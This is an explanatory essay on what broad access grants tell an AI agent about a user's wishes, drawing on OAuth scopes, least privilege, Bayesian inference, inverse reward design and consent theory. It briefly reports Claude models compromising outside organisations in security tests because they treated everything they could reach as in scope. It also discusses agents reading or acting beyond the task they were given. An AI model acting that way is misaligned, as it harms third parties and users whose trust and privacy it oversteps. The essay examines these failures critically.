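# What broad access tells an AI agent about what its user wants

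## What it means to give an agent access

An AI agent is software, built around a language model, that carries out a task by calling tools, reading data and changing things. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An agent can do very little until its principal gives it access to something, such as a mailbox, a folder, a code repository or a bank account. The act or setting that gives this access is a grant, and grants often give access to much more than the task requires.

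A user connects her entire mailbox to an agent and asks it to find the March invoice from her plumber. The mailbox also holds a folder of medical letters, which she has not mentioned and which no setting keeps the agent from opening. A search for "invoice" and "March" might also return a clinic's bill, or the agent might read everything to avoid missing the invoice. By connecting the mailbox, she might be showing that she is content for the agent to look at whatever it can reach, or only that she wanted the invoice and this was the way to get it.

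### The forms a grant takes

The crudest way to give an agent access is to share the user's password, which lets the agent do whatever the user can do. Older mail connections come close to this. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires Gmail's widest permission for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3, the protocols ordinary mail programs use to fetch and send messages. That permission covers reading, composing, sending and permanently deleting all of a user's mail.

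Many services offer OAuth instead, a standard that lets a program act on someone's account without learning the password. The program requests one or more scopes, each a fixed permission for one kind of operation, and the user accepts or refuses them on a consent screen. Google lists fourteen scopes for Gmail, with separate ones for reading, sending, drafts and settings. One gives access to labels and headers but not message bodies. The general scope for reading mail is described as "View your email messages and settings", and it covers every message in the account. None of the fourteen limits access to a particular folder, sender or month. A few scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, allow reading only while the user has the add-on running, so they are of little use to an agent that must search on its own. To let the agent open the plumber's invoice, the user therefore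 has to let it open every message.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that scopes are coarse because they cover an operator, such as "transfer money", while a task calls for an operation, such as transferring $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, and the user must agree or abandon the task. Sharma and colleagues argue that finer scopes would not help much, because amounts and recipients have too many combinations to list and some values do not exist until the agent is working. For example, nobody can write a scope in advance for "a quarter of my Citi balance".

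Once the user accepts, the service issues a token, a string that the program presents with each request. It is usually a bearer token, which means that anyone who holds it can use it and that the service treats every action within the scope alike. Developers also create tokens by hand. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. With an older type of token that covers whole repositories, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository that the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository alone.

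Organisations tend to give agents access by role. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) describes agents that receive a fixed set of credentials for everything the role might ever need, much as an employee's computer does. Microsoft's security guidance on agents describes how this access commonly grows. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick. The agent's job then expands from finding problems to fixing them, and the team adds wider access than it intended and rarely reviews it. Several modest grants can also add up, because an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository can connect information across all four and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

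Programmers often grant an agent access to their computers one directory at a time. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, can by default access the files in the directory where the user starts it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, it reads files without asking, but in its standard mode it asks before editing them or running most commands. When it asks to run a project's tests, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The software then saves a rule that Anthropic says applies to future sessions anywhere in the same repository. This is a standing grant, meaning it stays in force after the task for which the user made it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval during a run and 16 let users set boundaries. They observe that "always allow" clicks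 only widen those boundaries, because the products have no principled way to narrow them again.

### What the system permits and what the user entrusted

All of these can be coarse grants, meaning that the principal could not, or did not, divide them finely enough to match one task. Two sets describe what such a grant leaves open. The agent's technical permission, P, is everything the system lets it do. Its delegated scope, D, is what the principal has actually entrusted to it for the task, in words or by implication. D lies inside P (D ⊆ P), and anything in P but outside D (P \ D) is an out-of-scope action. The notation comes from *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026), an experiment with several agents that compete on shared infrastructure.

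In the mailbox, P includes opening any message. D includes searching for the plumber's name and opening the likely matches, and very probably opening an attachment, though the user didn't mention attachments. It is disputed whether D also includes looking briefly in the medical folder.

An administrator can in principle determine P from the settings. D depends on what the user said, what she meant and what a person in her position would ordinarily expect, and these may differ. Kanchi avoids this difficulty by giving each agent a written record of the resources assigned to it. The woman with the plumber gave her agent no such record, only the one sentence she typed.

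Computer security has long drawn this distinction. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called any release or modification of information "unauthorized" if it goes against the desire of the person who controls the information, whether or not it also violates the system's constraints. They added that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. In Kanchi's workplace example, an engineer with access to a live system restarts another team's service unasked and causes an incident, even though nothing blocked the restart. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an administrator caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction, but a user who tells the agent to pay $100 has not authorised it to pay $499.

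Claude Code keeps the two separate. The agent framework enforces the permission rules. This is the software around the model that supplies its tools, runs its steps and decides when to ask the user. Instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but, as Anthropic notes, don't change what the framework allows. A user who types "stay out of the medical folder" into such a system narrows D but leaves P unchanged.

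### Why the gap stays open

Under the old principle of least privilege, P should be no larger than D, which would leave no gap to interpret. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The military need-to-know rule is an instance of the same principle.

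In practice, access is often far broader than it needs to be. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which identities on several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, and a study of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated routines that build and test code) in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed. The first figure may overstate the excess, because some unused permissions exist for emergencies. Even so, excess on this scale seems to be the norm rather than a series of careless mistakes.

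An agent's access can be broader than its task largely because the two change at different rates. Kanchi points out that roles change slowly while tasks change hourly. A service account may be able to cancel any job in a project even when today's ticket covers a single pipeline, because organisations don't rewrite their access policies for every ticket.

The other difficulty is that a user cannot list every permission beforehand, because an agent discovers some of what it needs only once it has begun, as Wang and colleagues stress. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The GitHub assistant, for example,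 can summarize open issues with a token that only reads one repository. The user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs permission to write code, and the one after that may need a different repository. If she keeps each grant narrow, she will be interrupted again whenever a task needs more access.

Users also make errors when they must translate their own picture of what needs protecting into a very different specification language, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned. For example, the mailbox owner thinks of her mail in terms of people, such as her plumber and her doctor, but the consent screen lists "messages and settings".

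Kanchi concludes that least privilege for each task is not achievable at scale. Noyan disagrees, arguing that an agent's task, unlike an employee's, arrives as text that a program can read. Several experimental systems now use that text to narrow access, but the access they grant can still be much broader than the task requires. Noyan's scheme, for example, has a single permission for reading email among its fifteen, so an agent that needed one invoice could also read the user's medical letters.

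### Three views of a broad grant

On one view, a user who grants access consents to any use of it. She saw what the consent screen offered and could have declined, so an agent that stays within P does only what she agreed to. Some agents seem to have acted on something like this view. Kanchi quotes Anthropic's account of Claude models that compromised three outside organisations during security tests, falsely believing that "all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope".

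Another view holds that granting access only gives the agent an ability. Connecting the mailbox makes it possible to open the medical folder, as a front-door key makes it possible to enter every room of a house, but it doesn't show whether the owner would want that. On this view, any consent comes from her request for the invoice, so the agent must judge from that request what it may do.

A middle view treats the grant of access as weak evidence of what the user wants. A user who connects everything may be somewhat more relaxed about an agent reading her mail than one who refuses, but she may also have had no narrower option. On this view, the agent should interpret the grant in light of the task, so the same grant can support different conclusions depending on whether she asks for one invoice or a summary of everything that happened in March.

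### Looking and changing

Giving an agent permission to read things may not mean the same as giving it permission to change them. Saltzer and Schroeder listed the unauthorized release of information separately from its unauthorized modification, and designers still treat the two differently, though they disagree about which deserves more caution. Claude Code reads freely but asks before it edits. Google puts the general scope for reading a mailbox in its "restricted" class, along with the power to delete all the mail in it, but puts the scope for sending email on the user's behalf one class lower. This is probably because programmers worry most about bad edits, while mailbox owners worry most about who reads their mail.

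Looking is also much harder to notice. If the agent deleted the medical folder, the user would find out the next time she wanted a letter, but she might never know if it had only opened the letters. Someone who breaks into a flimsy cabinet with a good padlock leaves damage that the next legitimate user can see, but Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that a break-in on a computer usually leaves no physical damage.

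A user can't take back what an agent has read by disconnecting the account. It stays in the agent's context, the working text from which the model produces its next step, even after the permission is gone. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose treating any session that has had access to sensitive data as sensitive until the system discards that context.

The difference also affects measurement. Kanchi defines a violation as a state-changing action in P \ D, so a program can detect violations from logs without guessing at anyone's intent. By that definition, an agent that reads every medical letter in a mailbox but changes nothing has committed no violation, though the mailbox's owner would probably disagree.

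## How much a broad grant reveals about what the user wants

If a broad grant is weak evidence of what the user wants, as the middle view holds, it should be possible to say how weak. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, provides a way to do this. Let U be the claim that the user wants the agent to open the medical folder for this task, and let Pr stand for probability, since P already stands for technical permission. In its odds form the rule is:

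Pr(U | grant) / Pr(not U | grant) = [Pr(U) / Pr(not U)] × [Pr(grant | U) / Pr(grant | not U)]

The first bracket holds the prior odds that the user wants the folder opened, judging from the task alone. The second holds the likelihood ratio, which is how often users who want the folder opened would make this grant, divided by how often users who don't want it opened would make it. If both groups would make it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the grant should leave the odds unchanged.

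### The mailbox in numbers

Suppose that 2% of users who ask an agent to find a plumber's invoice would want it to open their medical folder during the search, and that the service only lets them grant access to the whole mailbox or none of it. Nearly everyone will grant access, say 98% of those who want the folder opened and 95% of those who don't. The rates differ because a few people would rather give up on the invoice than expose their mail. These percentages are illustrative.

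Of 1,000 such users, 20 want the agent to open their medical folder, and almost all of them connect their mailboxes. Of the other 980, 931 also connect theirs. About 20 of the roughly 951 people who grant access therefore want the folder opened, so the grant raises the probability from 2% to about 2.1%.

The evidence is stronger if the consent screen lists the folders separately and the user ticks the medical one. Perhaps 90% of users who want the agent to open that folder would tick it, and 10% of those who don't would tick it anyway because they select everything without reading the list. That gives 18 users from the first group and 98 from the second, so the probability that a user who ticked the box wants the folder opened is 18 in 116, or about 15.5%. The likelihood ratio has risen from 1.03 to 9, but most of the people who ticked the box still don't want the agent to open the folder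 for this task, because so few had any reason to want that.

Changing the request while keeping both likelihood ratios fixed gives the following:

| What the user asks for | Before the grant | After an all-or-nothing grant | After she ticks the medical folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plumber's invoice | 2% | 2.1% | 15.5% |
| A summary of everything that happened in March | 40% | 40.7% | 85.7% |
| The date of her last blood test | 90% | 90.3% | 98.8% |

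The task is much stronger evidence of what the user wants than an all-or-nothing grant is. Such a grant changes the estimate in every row by less than one percentage point, while a different request can change it from 2% to 90%. An agent that is unsure about the medical folder will usually learn more by rereading the request than by checking its permissions.

### Why the alternatives matter

Both consent screens give the agent the same technical permission over the medical folder. But one grant provides almost no evidence of what the user wants, while the other provides meaningful evidence, because the user had different alternatives on each screen.

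Listeners reason similarly about what speakers could have said. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) showed people small sets of objects and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word, such as "blue". Their model multiplies the prior probability that the speaker would refer to an object by the probability that she would choose that word for it, given the other words that fit. It assumes that speakers prefer words that apply to fewer objects. To measure the prior, they had another group bet on what a speaker meant by an unknown word. Those bets alone predicted the listeners' bets poorly (a correlation of 0.19). The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with the listeners' bets, or 0.87 without the predictions of exactly 0 or 100.

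This is the rational speech act model. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) explains it with three faces. One has a hat and glasses, one has only glasses and one has neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and says "glasses". Listeners tend to pick the face with only glasses, because the speaker could have said "hat" to mean the face with both. In the simplest version of the model, with equal priors, the probability of the face with only glasses is three quarters. If the speaker had no way to say "hat", the two faces with glasses would be equally likely. A user whose consent screen offers a single scope for reading mail is in the same position, because granting that scope is her only way to get the invoice found.

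The alternatives also need to be easy enough to use. Goodman and Frank describe experiments in which listeners allowed for how hard it would have been for a speaker to send a different message, whether the obstacle was a price in dollars or a slow on-screen keyboard. If the narrow option is three menus deep, a user's failure to choose it is weak evidence about what she wants.

A speaker, however, chooses her words to inform a listener, whereas a user may click "Allow" only to make the software work. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, call information of this kind "leaked" and treat it with the same mathematics as deliberate communication. They model a person as choosing an option c from a set C with probability

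Pr(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summed over every c′ in C.

Here r measures how much the person values a course of events, β measures how reliably she picks the best option, and ψ, the grounding function, connects each option to the behaviour that would follow from it. Jeon and colleagues apply this to robots, but the grounding function matters for permissions too. The value to a user of accepting a consent screen depends entirely on what she expects the agent to do next. If she expects it to search for an invoice, she is weighing that search. Two users who expect the same search may accept equally readily, even if one would hate to have her letters read and the other wouldn't mind.

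Economists call a choice menu-dependent when adding or removing other options changes what a person picks. A guest who would take an apple from a full bowl may not take the last one. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) gives two reasons why the act of choosing matters in itself, and both apply here. People may have to choose before they have made up their minds, as when a user faces a consent screen without having thought about her medical letters. People may also care about the process, including who does the choosing. The mailbox owner might look through the medical folder for the invoice herself and still object if an agent decided to do so.

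An agent can therefore misread a person's choice if it is wrong about which options they were choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger pack concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In simulations on small grids, Freedman and colleagues measured regret, the reward a robot loses compared with one that knows the person's real options. When the best option existed only in the robot's assumed set, average regret was 0.228 if that set also contained all the real options, and 2.059 if the two sets only partly overlapped. In the worst cases of partial overlap, the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true preferences.

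With a mailbox, an agent is likely to make the milder mistake. If it assumes the user could choose folder by folder when she saw only "all or nothing", it will put the probability at 15.5% instead of 2.1%. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, partly because this tends to help when the person really had the best option available. A user who gives a coarse grant often did not, so their suggestion is a poor guide here.

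### What makes a grant more informative

A grant reveals more about what a user wants when she had narrower options and understood them. In the folder-by-folder example, one in ten users ticked the medical folder without wanting it opened. If a clearer screen with the same choices cut that to one in a hundred, the probability that a user who ticked the folder wanted it opened would rise from 15.5% to about 65%.

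When and why the user granted access also matters. If she connected her mailbox two years ago to clear out newsletters, and the medical letters began arriving last spring, her decision cannot have reflected any view about those letters. If she granted access this morning for the invoice, she at least had this task in mind. Context plays a similar role in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer (2018)*, where a designer writes a separate objective for each environment and the robot combines them, keeping each paired with its environment, to estimate what she wants overall. A standing grant is usually no longer paired with the task that prompted it, because the access token doesn't record that task.

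Repeated all-or-nothing grants add less evidence than they seem to. If ten grants were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply and raise the 2% to about 2.7%. The real increase is probably smaller, because ten grants on similar screens mostly reflect the same lack of alternatives.

Leaving a folder out of a grant can be much stronger evidence of what the user wants than leaving it in. Suppose a screen starts with every folder ticked. Of the users who want the medical folder opened, 99% leave its tick in place, and so do 70% of those who don't want it opened, through haste or inattention. A remaining tick then favours the view that the user wants the folder opened by only 1.4 to 1. A removed tick counts against that view by 30 to 1, since 30% of those who don't want the folder opened would remove it but only 1% of those who do. For the summary of March, a remaining tick raises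 the probability from 40% to about 49%, while a removed one lowers it to about 2%. If the screen instead starts with every box empty, ticking a box takes the effort, so including a folder becomes the stronger evidence.

### Reading an instruction in its setting

Researchers who study how robots learn people's goals have developed the same idea for written objectives. In the main example in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice builds a robot for a place with lawns and dirt paths. Her reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour, favours reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so if the robot meets some and takes her formula literally, it may drive straight in.

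Inverse reward design treats the formula as evidence about what Alice wanted. The robot works out which true objectives would have led her to write this formula for the terrain she had in mind:

Pr(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ) | ξ ~ π(ξ | w̃, M̃)])

The weights Alice wrote are w̃, and the ones that express what she really wants are w\*. M̃ is the environment she had in mind, φ(ξ) lists the features of a path ξ, and π describes the paths a robot would take there under her formula. β now measures how good she is at writing formulas. She is more likely to write a formula the more she would value the behaviour it leads to in M̃. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each w\* given the formula she wrote. Since M̃ contains no lava, her formula is as likely under an objective that penalises lava heavily as under one that ignores it. The robot is therefore uncertain about lava in particular,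 and it plans for the worst case among the objectives that remain plausible.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation. Alice based her formula on maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the robot then faced maps where 5% of the squares were lava. Robots that used inverse reward design avoided lava much better than robots that followed the formula literally. Every method did worse when the robot had to rely on a classifier that could mistake lava for safe ground.

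In the permissions case, the medical folder corresponds to the lava. The user granted access with an invoice search in mind, and her feelings about the folder would rarely have affected that search. The grant is therefore good evidence that she wants the agent to search her ordinary mail, but almost no evidence about whether she wants it to read the letters in that folder. The agent also has a reason to be cautious with those letters in particular, but not with the whole mailbox.

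The comparison is weaker in other respects. Alice could write any formula she liked, while the user chose among a few options that the service had written. *Active Inverse Reward Design (2018)*, a follow-up to the original method, assumes the robot knows which options the designer had. An agent that holds a token often doesn't know what the consent screen offered or what the user was trying to do when she accepted. Planning for the worst case can also make an agent too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava, and a mail agent built this way might skip an unfamiliar folder called "House" that holds the invoice. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be an important remedy.

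*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)* also treats the stated reward as an approximation of an unknown true one, and it defines reward as depending only on the outcome, not on how it came about. Like Kanchi's definition of a violation, this definition does not cover an agent that reads a biopsy report but changes nothing, unless the outcome includes what the agent has read.

### Reading the state of the mailbox

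An agent can also look for evidence in how the user has arranged her things. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that Alice sends to a purple door. She forgets to mention a vase that stands in the way. Because she has been moving around the room for some time and the vase is intact, the robot can infer that she took care not to break it. The paper's algorithm considers the actions that could have led to the present state and finds the preferences that make that state most likely. In simple simulated rooms, a robot using the algorithm avoided the vase, while one that followed only the stated goal broke it.

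A mailbox also records its owner's choices. If she has moved each clinic letter into a separate folder by hand, or put passwords on some attachments, she has made an effort that the grant doesn't reflect. A separate folder is ambiguous, though, because people file letters to find them again as well as to keep them apart. A folder that the mail program created is even weaker evidence of what she wants. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes people's own actions produced the observed state.

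In the most relevant failure that Shah and colleagues report, a robot broke a vase in a far corner. Alice's route never took her near the vase, so the algorithm learned almost nothing about whether she cared about it. When the researchers left the algorithm uncertain about where Alice had started, it considered routes on which she might have broken the vase, and the robot avoided it. Similarly, a mailbox owner may never have let anyone else search her mail. If so, she has never had occasion to protect her medical folder from others, and the absence of a lock on it doesn't suggest that she is happy for them to read it.

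The method can also infer too much. The simulated robot saw a basket of apples beside some trees and concluded that it should pick more, although nobody had told it to. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is desirable when the robot has been given another task. Similarly, an agent with access to a mailbox might see 200 unanswered messages, decide that the owner wants them answered and start writing replies. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from grids to simulated robot movement, where it could reproduce a particular skill from a single observed state, but that is still far from inferring someone's privacy preferences from her filing habits.

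### The wish not to be interrupted

The best objection to treating a broad grant as weak evidence is that the user may have been choosing how often the agent would interrupt her, rather than what to expose. A user who tells Claude Code "Yes, and don't ask again" could have kept answering its questions one at a time. She chose the broad option over a narrower one, which should make her choice informative. If the agent now hesitates at every unfamiliar directory, or stops to ask whether it may look, it brings back the interruptions she tried to avoid. She knowingly accepted less control in exchange for fewer questions, so on this view an agent that holds back is overriding her decision.

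Jeon and colleagues provide some formal support with their concept of meta-choice. When people can respond to a robot in several ways, the kind of response they pick is itself evidence of what they want. Someone who switches the robot off has also chosen not to correct or instruct it. By the same reasoning, a user who grants a standing permission has chosen not to supervise each step, and an agent should take that into account.

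The usual reply is that a user's choice of broad access is evidence about how she wants the agent to pursue the task, not about whether she wants it to read beyond the task. To illustrate the first kind of evidence, suppose half of all users would rather not be interrupted. If 80% of them choose the broad option and only 20% of the others do, a user who chooses it has an 80% chance of preferring not to be interrupted, up from 50%.

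Its effect on U depends on whether people who dislike interruptions are also more willing to have their medical letters opened. If the two are unrelated, the likelihood ratio for U is 1. If they are related, and N holds for 70% of those who want the folder opened and 50% of the rest, the broad option attracts 62% of the first group and 50% of the second. The ratio is then 1.24, which raises the probability of U from 2% to about 2.5%. The same click can therefore be good evidence that she doesn't want to be interrupted but very poor evidence that she wants her letters read. An agent can usually respect both wishes by searching the ordinary mail without asking and leaving the medical folder alone.

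The reply is harder to defend when the invoice isn't in the ordinary mail. The agent can then ask, open the medical folder, or finish without the invoice. Opening the folder without asking makes sense only if the probability that she would object, multiplied by the harm if she does, is smaller than the harm of interrupting her. That harm is greater if she dislikes interruptions, which is a good reason for the agent to choose its own search terms, open a likely attachment or check the spam folder without asking. It is a much weaker reason to open the medical folder, where she would probably object and the agent cannot undo the harm by closing the letter. The agent can also report at the end that it found no invoice and did not look in that folder, which doesn't interrupt her.

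Still, the objection is persuasive in some cases. If a coding agent is working overnight and needs to read a neighbouring directory of ordinary source code, stopping might waste the night, and the user would probably not mind the agent reading it. Her choice of broad access is then a fair reason to continue. The agent would have a stronger reason if she had typed "look wherever you need to and don't ask me", but then her words would widen the delegated scope, and the agent would no longer have to infer her wishes from a setting. How often people who click "always allow" mean something like this is an empirical question.

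### Probable approval and permission

If the menu was clear, the grant is recent and the request points towards the folder, the probability that the user wants it opened could reach 95%. An agent that acted on that figure in 1,000 similar mailboxes would still open about 50 medical folders whose owners did not want them opened. Bayes' rule cannot determine whether that is acceptable, because that depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily the agent could have asked. The agent would have predicted the other 950 owners' wishes correctly, but even a better estimate of whether they would give permission would not mean that they had given it.

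## What consent covers when its limits are unstated

Feinberg (1986), in *Harm to Self*, restates an old maxim: "one cannot be wronged by that to which one consents". When the mailbox owner clicked "Allow", she didn't say whether she was consenting to everything the agent could then do or only to a search for the invoice. The agent wronged her by reading her medical letters if she consented only to the search, but not if she consented to everything, even though she may be upset that it read them.

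### Giving consent and being likely to give it

A person gives express consent by stating it or by a direct gesture, such as raising a hand in a vote. The mailbox owner would give it by typing "you can look in the medical folder too". She gives implied consent when her conduct shows that she agrees, though she doesn't say so. If she forwards a clinic's bill to the agent and asks whether she has paid it, she has plainly agreed to let the agent read it.

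A user consents tacitly when she stays silent though she could have objected. Suppose the agent announces that it will search every folder, including the medical one, unless she stops it, and she reads this and carries on with the conversation. In *Consent* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998), A. John Simmons treats implied consent as a form of tacit consent. He counts an act or a silence as consent only if it amounts to a choice in a clear situation free of coercion. If she had been asleep when the agent made its announcement, her silence would not have been consent.

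Silence is hard to interpret. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, warns that arguments from tacit or implied consent are "too capacious", because they may suggest that people consent to everything they don't actively oppose. People keep quiet because they haven't noticed what is happening, don't understand it, or expect to suffer for objecting. For example, a mailbox owner who hasn't changed a setting may never have opened the settings page.

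With presumed or hypothetical consent, the person does nothing. An agent that opens a mailbox owner's medical folder because "she would have agreed" is making a prediction about her, which Bayes' rule can improve. She could withdraw permission she had given, but not a prediction the agent made without telling her.

Simmons separates three things that people call hypothetical consent. Ideal consent is what fully rational people would agree to, and counterfactual consent is what actual people would have agreed to if pressed. He argues that appeals to either one show only that an arrangement is good or acceptable, whether or not anyone agreed to it. Dispositional consent is what people would have agreed to had they been able, and Simmons accepts it as a genuine justification by consent, as when doctors treat an unconscious accident victim. A mail agent might rely on dispositional consent if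 a hospital urgently needed to know its owner's allergies and she couldn't answer. It usually can't when she only wants an invoice, because she could answer if asked.

An agent that presumes consent and acts on its owner's settled values respects those values, but it leaves her out of the decision. As Sen argued, people may care who does the choosing.

### Three accounts of what a click covers

Suppose she clicked "allow all" without reading the screen and then typed her request for the invoice. Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* (2021) compares three accounts of which actions her consent would permit. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* explains the argument for each.

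On the mental account, a person's consent covers an action only if she intends to release the agent from its duty not to do it. The argument for this account is that consent matters because it lets people control their own moral boundaries, and they can do this most easily if they need only make up their minds. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend a view of this kind in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, treating consent as an attitude that nobody has to express. The mailbox owner had the invoice in mind and intended to allow the search for it. She had no intention about the medical letters, so on this account her consent doesn't cover them.

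On the successful communication account, the receiver must also understand that she intended her behaviour to permit the action. The argument is that she controls what others do only if they act because she consented. Her consent again doesn't cover the letters, because she had no intention about them for anyone to understand. It is also unclear who counts as the receiver of her click, since the mail service received it but gave the agent only a token.

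Both accounts require that the giver of consent intend to permit whatever the consent covers, and Dougherty rejects this requirement. Woodard illustrates the objection with a friend borrowing her summer home. She tells him to bring his dog, believing it is a golden retriever, but it is a Labrador. She seems to have consented to the Labrador, and would have done so even if she had privately intended to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of her words takes priority.

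On Dougherty's own account, an action falls within a person's consent if she has consented and not revoked it, and if the evidence sufficiently supports the view that she meant her behaviour to apply to that action. Both the evidence already available and the evidence the receiver of the consent would have after making the enquiries it ought to make must support this view. Conventions, context and knowledge of the person all count as evidence, and how much is needed depends partly on the harm a misunderstanding would do. Dougherty argues that consent matters because the receiver can appeal to it when justifying an action to the person who consented.

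The evidence that "allow all" covered the medical letters is the word "all". Against it, she asked for a plumber's invoice, the screen offered nothing narrower, the letters are sensitive and the agent could have asked in one line. This account therefore excludes the letters too. The accounts disagree when the facts change:

| May the agent open the medical letters? | Mental account | Successful communication | Evidential account |
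|---|---|---|---|
| She thought only of the invoice, and the screen offered all or nothing | No | No | No |
| The screen was the same, but she had decided that the agent could read anything | Yes | Only if the agent understood her click that way | Not until the agent has good evidence of her decision |
| A clear screen offered "search only" beside "allow all: open every message", and she clicked "allow all" unread | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |

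The last row is the hardest for accounts that depend on her intention. She could say she didn't intend to permit anything of the kind, but a developer who had written a clear screen with a real choice would reasonably feel let down. A defender of the mental account might answer that people who sign a document without reading it intend to permit whatever it describes, but many of them probably just want the screen to go away.

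The evidential account has difficulty with the careless user. Woodard points out that, for Dougherty, nobody can consent by accident, yet what a person consents to can be outside her control. The careless user clicked the button deliberately, but the evidence determined what her click covered. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets a standard for valid consent that she would fail. A person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other party is asking for, and the careless user did not understand what she was being asked for.

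If the unread click wasn't valid consent, her permission for the search has to come from the request she typed. Dougherty's account allows this, because asking someone to do something is one way of consenting to it. *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa 2022) gives the example of someone who takes a dog out of its owner's house and can justify this by saying the owner asked him to walk it. He could say the same whether the owner had lent him a key to one door or to the whole house.

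Ichikawa's main objection to Dougherty concerns the middle row. Someone asks to have friends over in a neighbour's back yard, and the neighbour nods and says yes, but a passing train drowns out the words. On Dougherty's principle, the visit falls outside the neighbour's consent because the evidence is too weak. If the visitor later finds better evidence, the consent covers the visit, although the neighbour has done nothing more. Ichikawa thinks it more natural to say that the neighbour consented all along and that the visitor has a separate duty to check. Both views imply that an agent should ask before opening the letters in the middle row. On Ichikawa's view, an agent that opened them without asking would have acted recklessly but stayed within the owner's consent.

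### Agreeing to an action under a description

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* says that a person consents to an action "under a certain description". Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill emphasise this in *Rethinking Informed Consent* (2007). *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* summarises their view as holding that consent waives ethical requirements only "in limited ways and particular contexts".

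O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent*, describes consent as a propositional attitude, which means that, like a belief or a hope, it is directed at a statement. A person may agree to A without realizing that A entails or causes B, so her agreement need not extend to B. At Alder Hey, a British hospital, some parents consented to the removal of tissue and later objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs are made of tissue, but O'Neill writes that "as a point of logic the parents were right".

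Google's scope description, "View your email messages and settings", includes viewing a biopsy report if the mailbox contains one. An owner who accepts that description hasn't necessarily agreed to let software read her biopsy report, and might have refused a request worded that way.

Applied strictly, this argument would also stop the agent from opening the plumber's attachment, which the user never mentioned. But O'Neill doesn't ask people to approve every detail, because a description can always be made more detailed, and long forms with boxes to tick may overwhelm the people they are meant to protect. She proposes giving people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw consent. A mail agent might show a short notice of the folders it plans to search, with a fuller list available and a button to stop. The notice would have to appear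 before the agent reads anything, because withdrawing consent can't undo the reading. O'Neill recognizes the same limit for surgery such as removing an appendix.

Consent can also be limited to a particular recipient. *Consent as a compositional act*, which builds on Manson and O'Neill, divides consent into who gives it, what they agree to and who receives it. If the mail agent passes the search to a second agent run by another company, the owner's consent doesn't obviously extend to that company.

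### The case for treating the grant as consent

People who rely on consent can't read each other's minds. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, imagines Arnold asking a surgeon, Beth, for an elective operation in a world without consent, where the operation is permissible only if Arnold truly wants it. Even if his request is sincere, he may later discover that he never wanted the operation, in which case Beth will have wronged him and owe him compensation. She might therefore reasonably refuse to operate.

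Consent solves this by letting Arnold take on the risk of his own mistake. Bolinger argues that consent can't do this if it requires a hidden intention, because Arnold might sign every form without having that intention, and Beth would be taking the same risk as before. Observable behaviour must therefore be enough, just as a person who says "I promise" without meaning it has still promised. Someone who tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow the car can't complain when the flatmate takes it, even if she spoke without thinking.

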